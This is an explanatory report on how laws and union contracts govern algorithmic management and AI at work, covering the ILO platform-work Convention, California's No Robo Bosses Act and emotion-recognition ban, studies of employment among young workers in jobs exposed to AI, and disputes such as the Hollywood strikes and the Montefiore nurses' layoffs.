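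His argument from the ordinary meaning of "review" is sensible, but the drafting history weakens it. An earlier draft gave workers a right to "human review", and the ILO's own staff suggested changing this to "review conducted by a human being". The final text has neither phrase, so a platform can argue that the negotiators deliberately chose something weaker. But the final text is broader than the draft in one respect, because it requires human involvement in explanations as well as reviews.

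There is little record of what the negotiators meant. De Stefano reports that the employers' and workers' spokespersons agreed Articles 14, 15 and 17 behind closed doors, with the committee's chair present, and that governments had fewer chances to put their views on record. He was assisting the workers' side at the request of the international union confederation, for which he had also drafted a proposed convention, so he is well informed about the negotiations but hardly neutral about how to interpret the result.

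The Convention sets a minimum, so governments can pass stronger laws of their own. A country could copy the directive's requirements for competence, authority and protection from reprisals.

### What campaigners won and lost

Negotiations took place at the conferences of 2025 and 2026. ITUC (2025), the international confederation of trade unions, asked for much more than a review of individual decisions, but the Convention includes none of these further demands. The confederation wanted platforms to consult workers' representatives on automated systems, aiming to reach collective agreements, and to let the representatives bring a technical expert. Where no agreement covered a system's effects on workers, a public authority would have to authorise the system and could inspect its source code.

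Forty organisations signed Privacy International's *Joint civil society declaration on the proposed Convention and Recommendation* (2026) on 21 May 2026. They included the ADCU, the union that had supported the Uber drivers, Kenyan transport workers, Indian gig workers and several religious organisations. They complained that the latest draft had weakened earlier protections, and asked for a public register of automated systems and a way to have automated decisions reversed.

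Privacy International's more detailed *Joint Civil Society comments on the draft Convention* (2026), written with two other groups, proposed three safeguards for closing accounts. The platform would have to warn the worker first, give written reasons at the time, and keep the account open until a person had completed any review the worker requested. The directive requires only the written reasons, so the campaigners were asking the ILO for more than the EU had granted. Under their proposal, the Ghent courier would have lost no income while the platform checked with the caretaker. But a platform would also have had to keep sending passengers to a driver accused of assault, unless governments allowed an exception for danger.

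The final text contains none of the three. The negotiators also weakened the rule on grounds for closure. The draft had prohibited closing an account on discriminatory or "otherwise unjustified" grounds, and the Convention replaced "unjustified" with "unlawful". A platform could lawfully drop a self-employed courier without good reason if her contract allows it to end the relationship at will. De Stefano argues that "unlawful" also covers arbitrary closures that breach the duty to act in good faith. That reading would help in countries whose contract law includes such a duty, but English law, for example, has no general one.

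The ITUC had also wanted the rule to cover restrictions on an account, such as showing a courier fewer orders. Such restrictions can reduce her income as much as a suspension, and she may not notice them. The Convention does not mention restrictions, though De Stefano thinks "suspension" can include them. The directive mentions them expressly.

Campaigners did make some gains. Privacy International and its partners had asked for a right of access to personal data, and the final text adds rights to have data corrected and erased. With access, the courier could find out that the three complaints came from one address. The Convention also brings self-employed workers under rules on safety at work, and platforms must give information about their systems to workers' organisations as well as to individual workers.

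Human Rights Watch, which had pressed for stronger protections throughout the drafting, called the Convention a major step. In September, Privacy International's *What will the new Convention on Decent Work in the Platform Economy* (2026) was similarly positive but criticised the vague wording on automated decisions. The conference had also planned to adopt a non-binding Recommendation with detailed guidance, but ran out of time. Privacy International had wanted the Recommendation to require platforms to explain how people oversee their systems. Governments must now interpret "appropriate human involvement" without that guidance.

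### Rights for one worker and decisions about thousands

A right to review helps the courier because somebody made a mistake about her. It is less useful when a platform changes its pay formula and thousands of couriers each earn 4% less, because nobody has made a mistake about any one of them. The Convention's right to review also does not cover price-setting or the allocation of work. Bot Populi concludes that individual rights will do little to change the balance of power unless workers can also bargain together.

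It suggests that governments require platforms to publish overall figures, such as how many accounts they close, how often a review reverses the closure, and how the results differ between groups of workers. This would not reveal trade secrets. A low reversal rate would be as ambiguous as a low override rate. But if couriers in one district lost their accounts three times as often as those elsewhere, a union or labour inspector would know to investigate that district first.

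Bargaining can deal with pay formulas directly. RIPESS (2026), an international network that promotes cooperatives and other social enterprises, cites a union in Massachusetts that represents 70,000 self-employed ride-hailing drivers. The union has won recognition and can negotiate over pay and openness about algorithms. RIPESS also wants workers to own the platforms. A cooperative would still need to detect fraud, but its couriers could choose who decides when to close an account.

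The Convention also bears on the loss of paid work, because platforms can use the data that couriers generate to develop technology that replaces them. Article 16 allows platforms to process personal data only for the legitimate purpose for which they collected it. Bot Populi suggests this could limit such reuse if governments define the purpose narrowly, as "delivering this order" rather than "improving our services". But Article 16 covers only personal data, so it may not prevent a platform from combining thousands of routes into an anonymous dataset and training a delivery robot on it.

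### The vote and the wait for ratification

The conference adopted the Convention by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. Each country has four votes, two for its government and one each for its employers and workers. The United States and New Zealand were the only governments to vote against it, so governments cast at most four of the eight opposing votes.

The American delegate, Lorenzo Riboni, objected to a prescriptive, binding treaty in a fast-changing part of the economy. The reporter Olivia Le Poidevin quotes him as warning that overly rigid rules "harm workers that they intend to help". Amending a treaty does take years, while a platform can change its software overnight, so the ITUC had proposed a faster procedure for amending some provisions. The final text does not include one. Riboni's objection applies more to the unions' proposals than to the adopted text, which sets no deadlines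 and lets governments decide what is "appropriate".

Britain, India, Argentina, Bangladesh, Chile and Libya abstained. Accounts differ on Germany, Australia and Japan. RIPESS lists Germany among 11 governments that abstained, but Dawn's *UN labour organisation adopts first treaty to protect gig workers* reports that Germany voted in favour. Bot Populi counts 14 abstaining governments, including Australia and Japan, but Human Rights Watch reports that Australia voted in favour, and Dawn reports the same of Japan.

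Employers had reason to accept the compromise. During the talks, they and a few governments had argued for more flexible rules. RIPESS quotes the United States Council for International Business, an employers' body, as calling it "a great achievement" that existing national laws on who counts as self-employed can remain. Campaigners had wanted the Convention to presume that a worker is an employee if the platform controls her pay, tasks and account, unless the platform proves otherwise. The EU directive requires member states to have such a presumption, but Convention 193 only requires states to classify workers correctly, mainly on the basis of how they actually work.

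The Convention comes into force 12 months after two countries have registered their ratification, in June 2027 at the earliest. It then binds only the countries that ratify it. Union leaders in Mauritius met the labour minister on 7 September 2026 to ask for ratification, according to *Mauritius*, a report from BWI, the international federation of building workers' unions. In *ILO adopts convention governing platform workers*, Littler, a law firm that represents employers, thinks the United States is unlikely to ratify but expects dozens of other countries to do so.

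EU countries would need to change little in their rules on automated decisions to comply with the Convention, because the directive already requires more. The Convention would make a bigger difference in countries without such rules. Couriers in Britain cannot rely on the directive, and their government has neither backed the Convention nor kept the general ban on automated decisions.

### Software and managers in ordinary workplaces

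Suppose the courier leaves the app for a job in a supermarket's warehouse in Ghent. A scanner records every item she collects, and software ranks the staff by items per hour. Each month the software sends her manager the names of the five slowest, and the manager decides whom to warn. She is on the list because her aisle holds crates of bottled water, which take longer to collect.

The directive no longer protects her, because the supermarket is not a platform. Article 22 of the GDPR applies only if the manager's part in the decision is token. The AI Act's duties for systems that evaluate workers start in December 2027 at the earliest. As an employee, she has the ordinary legal protection against unfair dismissal, which a self-employed courier lacks, but it may not let her find out how the software produced the ranking.

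Many managers now work with tools of this kind. In 2025 the OECD published a survey of 6,047 managers in six countries. *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?*, an article on Wolters Kluwer's labour law blog, reports that 90% of the American managers worked in firms that used at least one tool for algorithmic management, compared with an average of 79% for the European countries in the survey. These figures include firms that use a single tool to plan shifts, so they don't mean that software makes most decisions about staff.

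Nearly two-thirds of the managers who used the tools had at least one concern about trusting them, such as unclear responsibility for decisions or difficulty following the software's logic. Managers also often said that the tools improved their decisions, which is possible because a manager may get better results from a ranking he doesn't fully understand. But the managers were judging their own decisions, and the workers they managed might have answered differently. The survey did not check whether the decisions were right or how often managers disagreed with the software.

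The University of Oxford's *Regulating AI at Work* (2026), a policy brief based on work led by the law professor Jeremias Adams-Prassl, warns that relying on AI distances managers from their own decisions, which they may no longer fully control or even understand, and that this could make the decisions worse. In the warehouse, a manager who walks the aisles knows about the bottled water and can ignore the ranking, but one who runs three sites from an office may know only the five names. If head office also expects him to warn everyone on the list, he is in much the same position as naviHealth's care coordinators.

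The Wolters Kluwer article argues that the Convention's rules on explanation and review could serve as a model for all workplaces, because workers need them whenever software shapes a decision that threatens their livelihood. The ILO's 2011 convention on domestic workers is a precedent, since it anticipated protections that the organisation later extended more widely. In an article for Bot Populi, Public Services International, a federation of public sector unions, says that algorithmic scheduling is spreading into care work and affects the people who receive care as well as staff.

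The article also gives the main argument against copying the rules unchanged, that workplaces differ in how much the software matters and in how workers can already appeal. The directive's central rule, that a person must make the decision to close a worker's account, would add little in the warehouse, because a manager already signs the warnings and dismissals. The courier would gain more from the rules on decisions that software supports, which would entitle her to an explanation of the ranking even though a person decided. Her manager would benefit from protection against reprisals for disregarding the ranking.

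Consultation might prevent the problem. A warehouse worker who saw the plan for the ranking could have pointed out that some aisles hold heavier goods. In an earlier OECD survey of more than 5,000 workers in finance and manufacturing, workers were more likely to report that AI had improved their performance and working conditions if their employers consulted staff or their representatives about new technology. Consultation may not have caused the improvement, since employers who consult their staff may also treat them better in other ways. The survey also didn't cover warehouses or people who had already lost their jobs.

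### The planned Quality Jobs Act

The European Commission intends to propose new rules on work in a Quality Jobs Act, which its president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced in September 2025. The proposal is due in mid-December 2026. The Commission must consult employers and unions before it proposes social legislation, and it began doing so in December 2025. The consultation covered algorithmic management, subcontracting, and health and safety, among other subjects.

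In the same month, the European Parliament asked the Commission for legislation on algorithmic management in all workplaces. Parliament wanted a person to make every decision on hiring, dismissal, contract renewal, pay and discipline. The European Trade Union Confederation, which has called for such a directive since 2022, wants people to stay in control of decisions about workers and unions to have a say before an employer introduces a system. For the warehouse, that would mean negotiating over the ranking before managers received the first list.

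BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, opposes new legislation on algorithmic management. It argues that the GDPR, the AI Act and existing laws on consultation and workplace safety already cover it, and that further rules would burden companies. Employers have a point about timing, because nobody can know all the gaps the AI Act will leave until its duties on high-risk systems apply. But some are already visible in its text, which, for example, contains no duty to negotiate over a system and no protection for a manager who disregards a ranking.

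Even if the Commission proposes everything the unions want, Parliament and the member states must agree on the text, and countries then need time to write it into national law. The Platform Work Directive took five years from the Commission's proposal in December 2021 to the deadline for national laws. At the same pace, the warehouse worker would wait until the end of 2031.

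## California's No Robo Bosses Act: a union bill vetoed, narrowed and signed

California has already legislated on part of algorithmic management, while European unions are still waiting for a proposal. From 1 July 2027, the No Robo Bosses Act (SB 947) will require employers in the state to have a person check any dismissal or disciplinary decision that they base mainly on software. It applies to ordinary workplaces such as warehouses. Unions sponsored the bill but lost much of what they had asked for before Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026.

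### Automatic warnings in a Baltimore warehouse

One of the best-known accounts of dismissal by software is a letter that Amazon's lawyer sent on 4 September 2018 to the National Labor Relations Board, a federal agency that investigates unfair treatment of workers who organise. The letter concerned a man who had contested his dismissal from a warehouse in Baltimore. Lecher (2019), in *Amazon letter shows company uses an automated system*, revealed that it described a system that tracked each worker's productivity and automatically generated warnings and terminations. CBS News' *Amazon under fire for software that recommends firing workers* reports that Amazon dismissed about 300 full-time workers at the warehouse for inefficiency in roughly a year, about a tenth of the workforce.

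The system also recorded "time off task", the minutes in which a worker scanned no packages. According to KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot*, managers asked workers each day about absences, such as visits to the toilet, and could stop a warning if the answer satisfied them. According to the letter, the system fired workers after several warnings.

Amazon replied that it was "absolutely not true" that an automatic system dismissed people. It said that the lawyer had made a mistake and that supervisors could override the process. Showing that no supervisor had singled the man out helped Amazon before the labour board, but once the letter was public, it helped the company to show that supervisors were in charge.

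The two accounts are also closer than they sound. If supervisors could stop a dismissal but did not have to approve it, they were "on the loop" rather than "in the loop". Judging whether this oversight was meaningful would require figures on how often supervisors intervened and why.

### Why Newsom vetoed SB 7

State senator Jerry McNerney introduced the first No Robo Bosses Act, SB 7, in March 2025. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored it, which in California means promoting a bill and often helping to draft it. SB 7 would have required employers to give workers and job applicants advance notice of automated systems used for decisions about them. Workers would have received a second notice if an employer disciplined or dismissed them primarily on the basis of such a system. The bill would also have barred employers from using customer ratings as the main input for decisions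 about staff.

The legislature passed SB 7 in September, and Newsom vetoed it on 13 October. HR Dive quotes his complaint that the bill imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses that used "even the most innocuous tools". He also wanted employers to be able to reward staff for good customer ratings. His third reason, quoted in the Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *SB 947* (2026), was that legislators should first see how well the state privacy agency's forthcoming rules on automated decisions worked.

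The objection to notices has some merit, because an employer that had to announce every scheduling tool might send so many notices that workers stopped reading them. But Newsom could have addressed that concern and still kept workers informed by asking for advance notice only of systems used for discipline and dismissal.

### How the second bill shrank

McNerney tried again in 2026 with SB 947, which the Teamsters union co-sponsored. From the start, the bill left out advance notice and the rules on job applicants. The early version was otherwise tougher than SB 7, but legislators removed most of its new provisions. The table compares the version the Senate labour committee considered in April with the final Act.

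| | SB 947 in April 2026 | SB 947 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| When a person must review | Software assists the decision | The employer relies primarily on software |
| What the reviewer does | Conducts an independent investigation | Corroborates the decision, possibly with the software's own data |
| Workers covered | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Predicting workers' behaviour | Banned | Banned if used to punish workers for exercising legal rights |
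| Customer ratings as main input | Banned | No ban |
| Using personal data to set pay | Restricted | No restriction |
| What a worker can request | A copy of her data, the software's output and the other evidence | A description of her data |
| Who can go to court | Workers, their unions and public officials | Public officials |

Many of these changes follow objections from a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce, the state's main business lobby. The coalition complained that the April version required a full investigation even if software contributed only 1% of a decision. It argued that a ban on prediction would stop banks from using software that detects fraud, including fraud by employees, and that handing over evidence could expose confidential statements by colleagues. It also feared that any misstep would lead to expensive lawsuits, even for the smallest firms.

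Uber and Lyft objected to the bill covering contractors. They pointed out that a 2025 California law lets ride-hailing drivers unionise and bargain over account closures, and that a ballot measure already guaranteed drivers an appeal. Cities and counties said nobody had shown them examples of public employers misusing such systems, and that union contracts already let their staff contest dismissals.

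The sponsors answered that SB 947 let employers use any software they liked as long as a person checked the most serious decisions. To show that employers were not already doing this, they cited a 2025 survey by ResumeBuilder, a commercial service for job seekers. In the survey, 60% of managers said they used AI for important decisions about staff, and a fifth of those said they let it make final decisions without human input. That would be 12% of all the managers surveyed, although the survey cannot show how many of those decisions were dismissals.

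The sponsors also described Amazon Flex delivery drivers who lost their work through an app and nurses whose pay was set by an app. The final Act addresses neither problem, because it does not protect independent contractors such as the drivers and no longer has a rule on pay.

The Senate committee's analysis also describes the case of a Mr Diallo, whose former manager had failed to renew his contract in a new computer system. His entry pass stopped working, the system locked him out of his accounts, and security staff escorted him from the building. The company took three weeks to find out why. Committee staff wrote that this was exactly the kind of dismissal the bill addressed. Yet the Act excludes "identity and access management tools", and it would not cover Diallo at all if he was a contractor rather than an employee.

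The Chamber still opposed the narrower bill because of compliance costs and possible penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The review itself need not take much staff time. If a large warehouse dismissed 300 people a year and spent an hour checking each case, the checks would take 300 hours, or about two months of one employee's time. Employers also have to work out which of their tools the Act covers, prepare notices and keep records. These tasks may be a bigger burden for small firms, which are not exempt because the Act sets no minimum number of employees.

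The Assembly approved the bill 53 to 14 and the Senate 28 to 10, according to *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. Newsom signed the bill on the same day as SB 951, which requires employers to disclose when AI causes a mass layoff.

### One dismissal under SB 947

Suppose a woman collects orders in a warehouse in Fresno. In September 2027 her scanner loses its connection for 47 minutes. She keeps working, but the log shows no scans. The software counts this as her third long absence and recommends that the company dismiss her.

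The Act applies if the software is an "automated decision system". The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), defines this as a process derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that produces a score, classification or recommendation, assists or replaces human judgement, and materially affects people. This definition is broader than the EU AI Act's. The California law excludes a "calculator" or "database", and an employer could argue that a count of items per hour is one of these, but a recommendation to dismiss someone goes well beyond counting.

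The company may not fire her based "solely" on the software's recommendation. If it relies "primarily" on the software, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision, a requirement that addresses the gap the word "solely" left in European law.

A human resources officer who has never met the woman receives the case. The Act suggests evidence such as managers' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews and interviews with witnesses. If the officer calls the warehouse, a supervisor may remember the fault. Once the officer concludes that the software's output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the Act bars the company from using it to dismiss the woman. The officer's finding therefore has more legal weight than an overseer's finding under the AI Act.

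But the Act also allows the officer to use the data that went into the software's output. She can open the scanner log, see a gap of 47 minutes and confirm the recommendation without calling anyone.

The company must then give the woman a separate, plain-language notice when it tells her of the dismissal. The notice must state that the company relied primarily on an automated system and that a person corroborated the output. It must also name someone she can contact and tell her that the company may not retaliate against her for using her rights. If she asks, the company must provide a "meaningful, objective description" of her data. A useful description would include the date and length of the gap, so that she could work out what had gone wrong.

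By then she has lost her job. The Act does not entitle her to respond before the decision or to a second review afterwards, which the courier in Ghent could demand. The woman in Fresno can complain to California's Labor Commissioner, who can investigate and order temporary relief. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), advice for employers, says remedies could include reinstatement. But if the officer checked the log as the Act permits, the company may not have broken this law, even though it dismissed her because of a fault in its own equipment.

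### Who decides what "primarily" means

The Act does not define "primarily", so the employer is the first to judge whether it applies. If the employer decides that the software was only one of several factors, it does not have to corroborate the output or send a notice. The worker may then never learn that software was involved, and so have no reason to complain.

If a case does reach the Labor Commissioner or a court, and someone shows that the employer used an automated system, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The Amsterdam appeal court took a similar approach to Uber. But the California provision refers to "a disciplinary or deactivation decision" and does not mention dismissal, although legislators removed "deactivation" from the rest of the bill. An employer might argue that the burden of proof does not shift for a dismissal,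 though a dismissal for low productivity is probably also disciplinary.

Advance notice would have made it easier to show that an employer used such a system. Some workers will have other sources of information. A 2021 law requires warehouse employers in California to give workers a written description of their quotas, and forbids them from punishing anyone for missing a quota that leaves no time for breaks or the toilet. Larger businesses may also have duties under the privacy agency's rules, which still apply alongside the Act. An office worker whose employer scores her computer activity may have less information.

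A harder problem arises when software chooses which workers a manager reviews. Suppose it picks the five slowest of 200 workers, and a manager reads their personnel files. He finds that one has often been late and dismisses her for that. The company can say it relied primarily on her lateness, but nobody has looked at the files of the other 195, some of whom may have been late more often. The Dutch childcare model created the same problem.

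### Checking software against its own data

SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), a blog article, objects that reviewers may check a machine's work with the machine's own numbers. A reviewer could still use the log to catch an error in how the software added up the woman's idle minutes. But if the log is wrong or leaves out the reason for a gap, checking against it will make the mistake look correct, as the employers' annual figures did in Robodebt.

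The April version would have avoided this by requiring an independent investigation. The final Act only requires the employer to "direct a human" to do the review, and it sets no standard for that person's training, knowledge of the job or available time. It also doesn't require the reviewer to be independent of the manager who wants the dismissal. It prohibits retaliation against employees who help to enforce it, which might protect a reviewer who refuses to corroborate an output, but the EU directive protects such staff explicitly. Many reviewers perform badly in experiments, so even an honest check may miss errors that an interview with the worker would reveal.

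Unionised workers may be able to negotiate better protections than the Act provides. The Act does not apply where a collective agreement explicitly waives it, sets out pay and working conditions, and protects workers from algorithmic management. A union could give up the statutory review in exchange for a right to speak before any dismissal. Local governments argued that this exemption would make essential software a subject of pay talks, which is partly why it appeals to unions.

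### Enforcement without workers' lawsuits

Only the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce SB 947, so workers cannot sue under it. In the Robodebt and Uber cases, the people affected could go to court themselves. Workers in California can still use other laws, such as those against discrimination, and a notice that software drove the decision might help them.

The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If an employer dismissed 300 people without the required check, and each case counted as one violation, it would owe $150,000. A court can add punitive damages and legal costs, which could make the total much higher, but someone in government has to bring the case first. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 947* (2026) estimated that a broader version of the bill would cost the state's labour department at least millions of dollars a year. Earlier drafts required the Labor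 Commissioner to enforce the law, but later ones only allowed it, according to the summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026).

Annette Bernhardt, who studies workplace technology at the University of California, Berkeley, still regards the package of laws as a breakthrough because employers previously had "literally no rules of the road". Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, also quotes her saying that much more remains to be done. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the union federation, called the signing a victory and said unions would keep pushing for regulation (California Federation of Labor Unions, 2026).

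### A ban on reading emotions

Newsom signed another union-sponsored bill, AB 1883, on the same day. It bans employers from using AI surveillance tools to recognise, infer or predict a worker's emotional state, or to collect neural data (measurements of the nervous system). SmarterArticles reports that it takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $500 per violation.

SB 947 lets an employer use a productivity score if a person corroborates it, but AB 1883 does not let an employer use a tool to infer that a call-centre worker is angry, even if a manager confirms it. Enforcers of AB 1883 therefore need to establish only what the tool does, not how carefully somebody checked its output. The EU's platform directive takes a similar approach to data about workers' emotions.

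Deciding which tools infer emotion will be difficult. Software that labels a worker's voice "frustrated" plainly does, but software that measures only how fast she speaks probably does not, even though her manager may draw the same conclusion from it. The law also exempts tools used to ensure safety. That makes sense for a camera that warns a driver who is falling asleep, but an employer could try to claim the exemption for a stress monitor for office staff.

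### Federal moves against state AI laws

In December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force would have to persuade a judge that SB 947 conflicts with federal law or the constitution. That may be harder than challenging a law on how companies develop AI, because states have long regulated how employers treat their staff. McNerney also left less room for conflict by exempting systems that employers need to comply with federal rules or contracts on defence, space and aircraft development.

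Congress could do more damage by passing a law that overrides state rules on AI, including those for workplaces. ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that Newsom complained of an "absence of federal leadership" when he signed the bills. The day before, Trump had announced a voluntary accord under which technology companies would police themselves, but it does not override state law. Newsom leaves office in January 2027 and SB 947 takes effect that July, so his successor's administration will decide how much effort to put into enforcing it.

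## Jobs kept for people: employment evidence, union contracts and new laws

The No Robo Bosses Act will require Californian employers to check dismissals that rest mainly on software, but employers will still be free to eliminate a job and have software do the work. Unions have tried to prevent such replacement through contracts and laws. There is disagreement about whether many jobs are already at stake. American evidence up to late 2026 shows no general loss of employment, but it shows a growing employment gap for young people in the occupations where AI can do the most.

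### Young workers in the payroll records

The best-known evidence of harm comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a study by three Stanford economists first published in August 2025 and revised a year later. It uses records from ADP, which runs payroll for many American employers, and follows firms that appear in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms have between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers.

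The economists sort occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how far a language model could take over their tasks. Software development and customer service are among the exposed occupations. They track employment by age in each group from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three by June 2026. That left 89 young workers in the exposed groups for every 100 at the start, 19% fewer than the 110 there would have been if employment had kept pace with the other groups. A year earlier the shortfall was 15%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

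Firms mostly hired fewer of these young people, so the 19% largely reflects applicants who were not hired rather than workers who lost their jobs. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell in both exposed and less exposed occupations.

To find out whether AI replaces or helps workers, the economists also used data on what people ask Anthropic's model Claude to do. Employment of young workers fell most in occupations where users mainly hand whole tasks to Claude, and did not fall in the same way where they mainly use it to help with their own work. Young workers may be more affected because AI is good at what people learn from textbooks and written procedures, which is most of what new graduates have to offer, and less good at what people learn on the job.

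### Interest rates, education and the pandemic

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. Rising interest rates are another possible explanation, because they make borrowing more expensive, which discourages hiring, and they started to rise in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. But adjusting for interest rates leaves the gap almost unchanged, and the occupations high rates hurt most, such as construction, tend to be the ones AI affects least.

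Adjusting for education makes a bigger difference. Employment of young workers grew 18 percentage points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. When the economists adjust for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap halves to 9 points. The data don't show which of two explanations is right. The pandemic may have damaged the education of recent graduates, in which case AI has less to do with the slower growth than the raw figures suggest. Or AI may be replacing the knowledge that a degree provides, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect it was meant to isolate.

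Occupations exposed to AI did unusually well in the pandemic and then lost ground, so part of their decline was a return to normal. By November 2022 they were back at about their earlier relative position, and they kept falling for more than three years. But Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that the decline becomes noticeable only in 2024 once they adjust for each firm's overall hiring. They conclude that other factors probably explain at least part of the earlier fall. A 2024 start is also more plausible, because few employers could have reorganised their work around a chatbot within months of its release.

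The most serious doubt concerns the sample, which over-represents large firms and exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the employment gap between the most and least exposed young workers was about 13 points in the payroll data but only about 2 points in a large government survey, and the latter could be due to chance. In their summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the economists trace the discrepancy mainly to education, health care and public administration. They also cite government administrative records that show a pattern similar to theirs.

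### No general loss of jobs

Other researchers have looked for disruption across the whole economy and not found it. The Budget Lab at Yale University, a policy research centre, examined the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The researchers' own Brookings article, *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, reports that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI hardly moved. The share of unemployed people who came from exposed occupations did not rise either. The mix of occupations changed slightly faster than when computers and the internet arrived, but this faster change had begun before ChatGPT's release. An update on 14 October 2026 again found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

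Official figures also show little sign of disruption. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, although the number of jobs stopped growing that month (Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026)).

A study of new graduates is harder to reconcile with the payroll records. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked at unemployment from June to August 2026, when most graduates start looking for work. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 was not unusually high for the season and had not risen significantly compared with older graduates or with young people without a degree. The result did not change when they added people who wanted a job but were not actively searching.

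| Research | Who it covers | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Full-time staff of firms using ADP | Employment by age and occupation, to June 2026 | Ages 22–25 in exposed jobs 19% behind; no general loss |
| Yale Budget Lab | The whole workforce | Mix of occupations, employment and unemployment, to October 2026 | No clear link with AI |
| Fairlie and Wu | Graduates aged 22–25 | Unemployment in summer 2026 | No unusual rise |

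The small size of the affected group explains much of the disagreement. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, and 57% of them worked in exposed occupations in November 2022, so these young workers in exposed jobs were fewer than 6 in 100 of the sample. If their number ends up a fifth lower than it would have been, total employment is only about 1% lower, which a study of the whole workforce could easily miss. The Yale researchers acknowledge this, comparing their method to one that would notice a burning house but might miss a small fire on the stove.

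The studies also count different things. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a café contributes to the payroll study's decline in exposed occupations, yet she is not unemployed. Total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the payroll data fell by only about 2%, because jobs in less exposed occupations made up for most of the loss, which is consistent with a normal unemployment rate.

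Measures of exposure estimate what AI could do, not what employers use it for. The Yale researchers found little correlation between exposure and use of Claude. If many exposed workplaces hardly use AI, comparing exposed workplaces with less exposed ones will understate AI's effect where employers do use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried several other measures and got similar results.

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the group RAISE US published a larger estimate. They calculate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019 (reported in Irwin and Brown 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). They too think employers are hiring less, not dismissing more. But the estimate assumes the earlier trend would have continued, and they caution that interest rates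 and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

### At risk of automation, or exposed to AI

The OECD estimates that 27% of employment across the richer countries is in the occupations at highest risk of automation. It also finds that employment has grown in the occupations most exposed to AI. Karamanli (2026) cites both findings in *The role of the OECD in evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence*, a report for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe.

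The occupations most exposed to AI and those at higher risk of automation employ different people. Women, for example, are underrepresented in the most exposed occupations but overrepresented in some that may be at higher risk of automation, such as clerical work. An exposed occupation may also grow because AI makes its workers more productive and customers then want more of what they produce. In the American payroll data, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 4% between November 2022 and June 2026, compared with about 6% for all workers.

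The 27% figure is not a forecast that those jobs will disappear, and campaigners exaggerate the danger when they cite it alone. Employers who mention only the growth overlook young workers.

### What the Hollywood writers won

The best-known contract on AI came out of the 2023 American film and television writers' strike, which lasted 148 days. The agreement between the Writers Guild of America and the studios ran until May 2026. It removed much of the financial reason to replace writers with AI but did not prohibit the technology.

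Under the 2023 agreement, AI was not a writer, and text it produced did not count as literary or source material. If a studio had a chatbot draft a screenplay and hired a writer to improve it, the studio therefore had to pay and credit that person as the first writer. Without this rule, the studio would have paid the lower rate for a rewrite, and the writer might have had to share credit with the software's output. The studio also had to disclose that the draft came from AI and could not require the writer to use such software. Separate terms set a minimum number of writers for many television series.

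These rules were fairly easy to enforce because they depended on where a text came from, not on how carefully somebody had reviewed it, though they relied on studios to be honest about the source. They also worked only while the studio still wanted a writer, since a rule about rewrite pay doesn't help writers if nobody commissions the series.

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, also went on strike in 2023 and settled that November. The settlement requires producers to obtain an actor's consent and pay for the use of a digital replica. Actors can refuse to let producers use their faces and voices, which gives them a form of leverage that most office workers lack.

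### Twelve nurses in the Bronx

A dispute at Montefiore, a New York hospital, shows how hard it can be to apply contract terms on AI. The hospital's nurses returned to work in February 2026 after a 41-day strike that won them protections against AI. On 28 May, Montefiore announced that it would eliminate 12 nursing positions from 12 July, according to The Rupture Brief's *Montefiore Nurses File a Second Grievance Over Jobs Sent to Datavant* (2026).

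Montefiore laid off 12 utilization review nurses and gave their work to a contractor, Datavant. The nurses checked that records described each patient's treatment in the codes insurers require before they pay. They worked for the hospital, unlike naviHealth's care coordinators, who reviewed patients' stays for insurers. TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026) reported in July that the nurses' union, the New York State Nurses Association (NYSNA), blamed AI-powered software for the layoffs.

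The hospital called the tool a "nonclinical program that helps facilitate the paperwork process", and its executives said they did not know exactly which technology Datavant used. Under the contract, if AI reduces staffing or harms patient care, the hospital must meet the union to discuss how to avoid the effects. That clause may not apply if nobody can establish that the tool is AI. Another clause stops the hospital from requiring nurses to use AI that overrides reasonable clinical decisions, but it doesn't apply if the program is not clinical.

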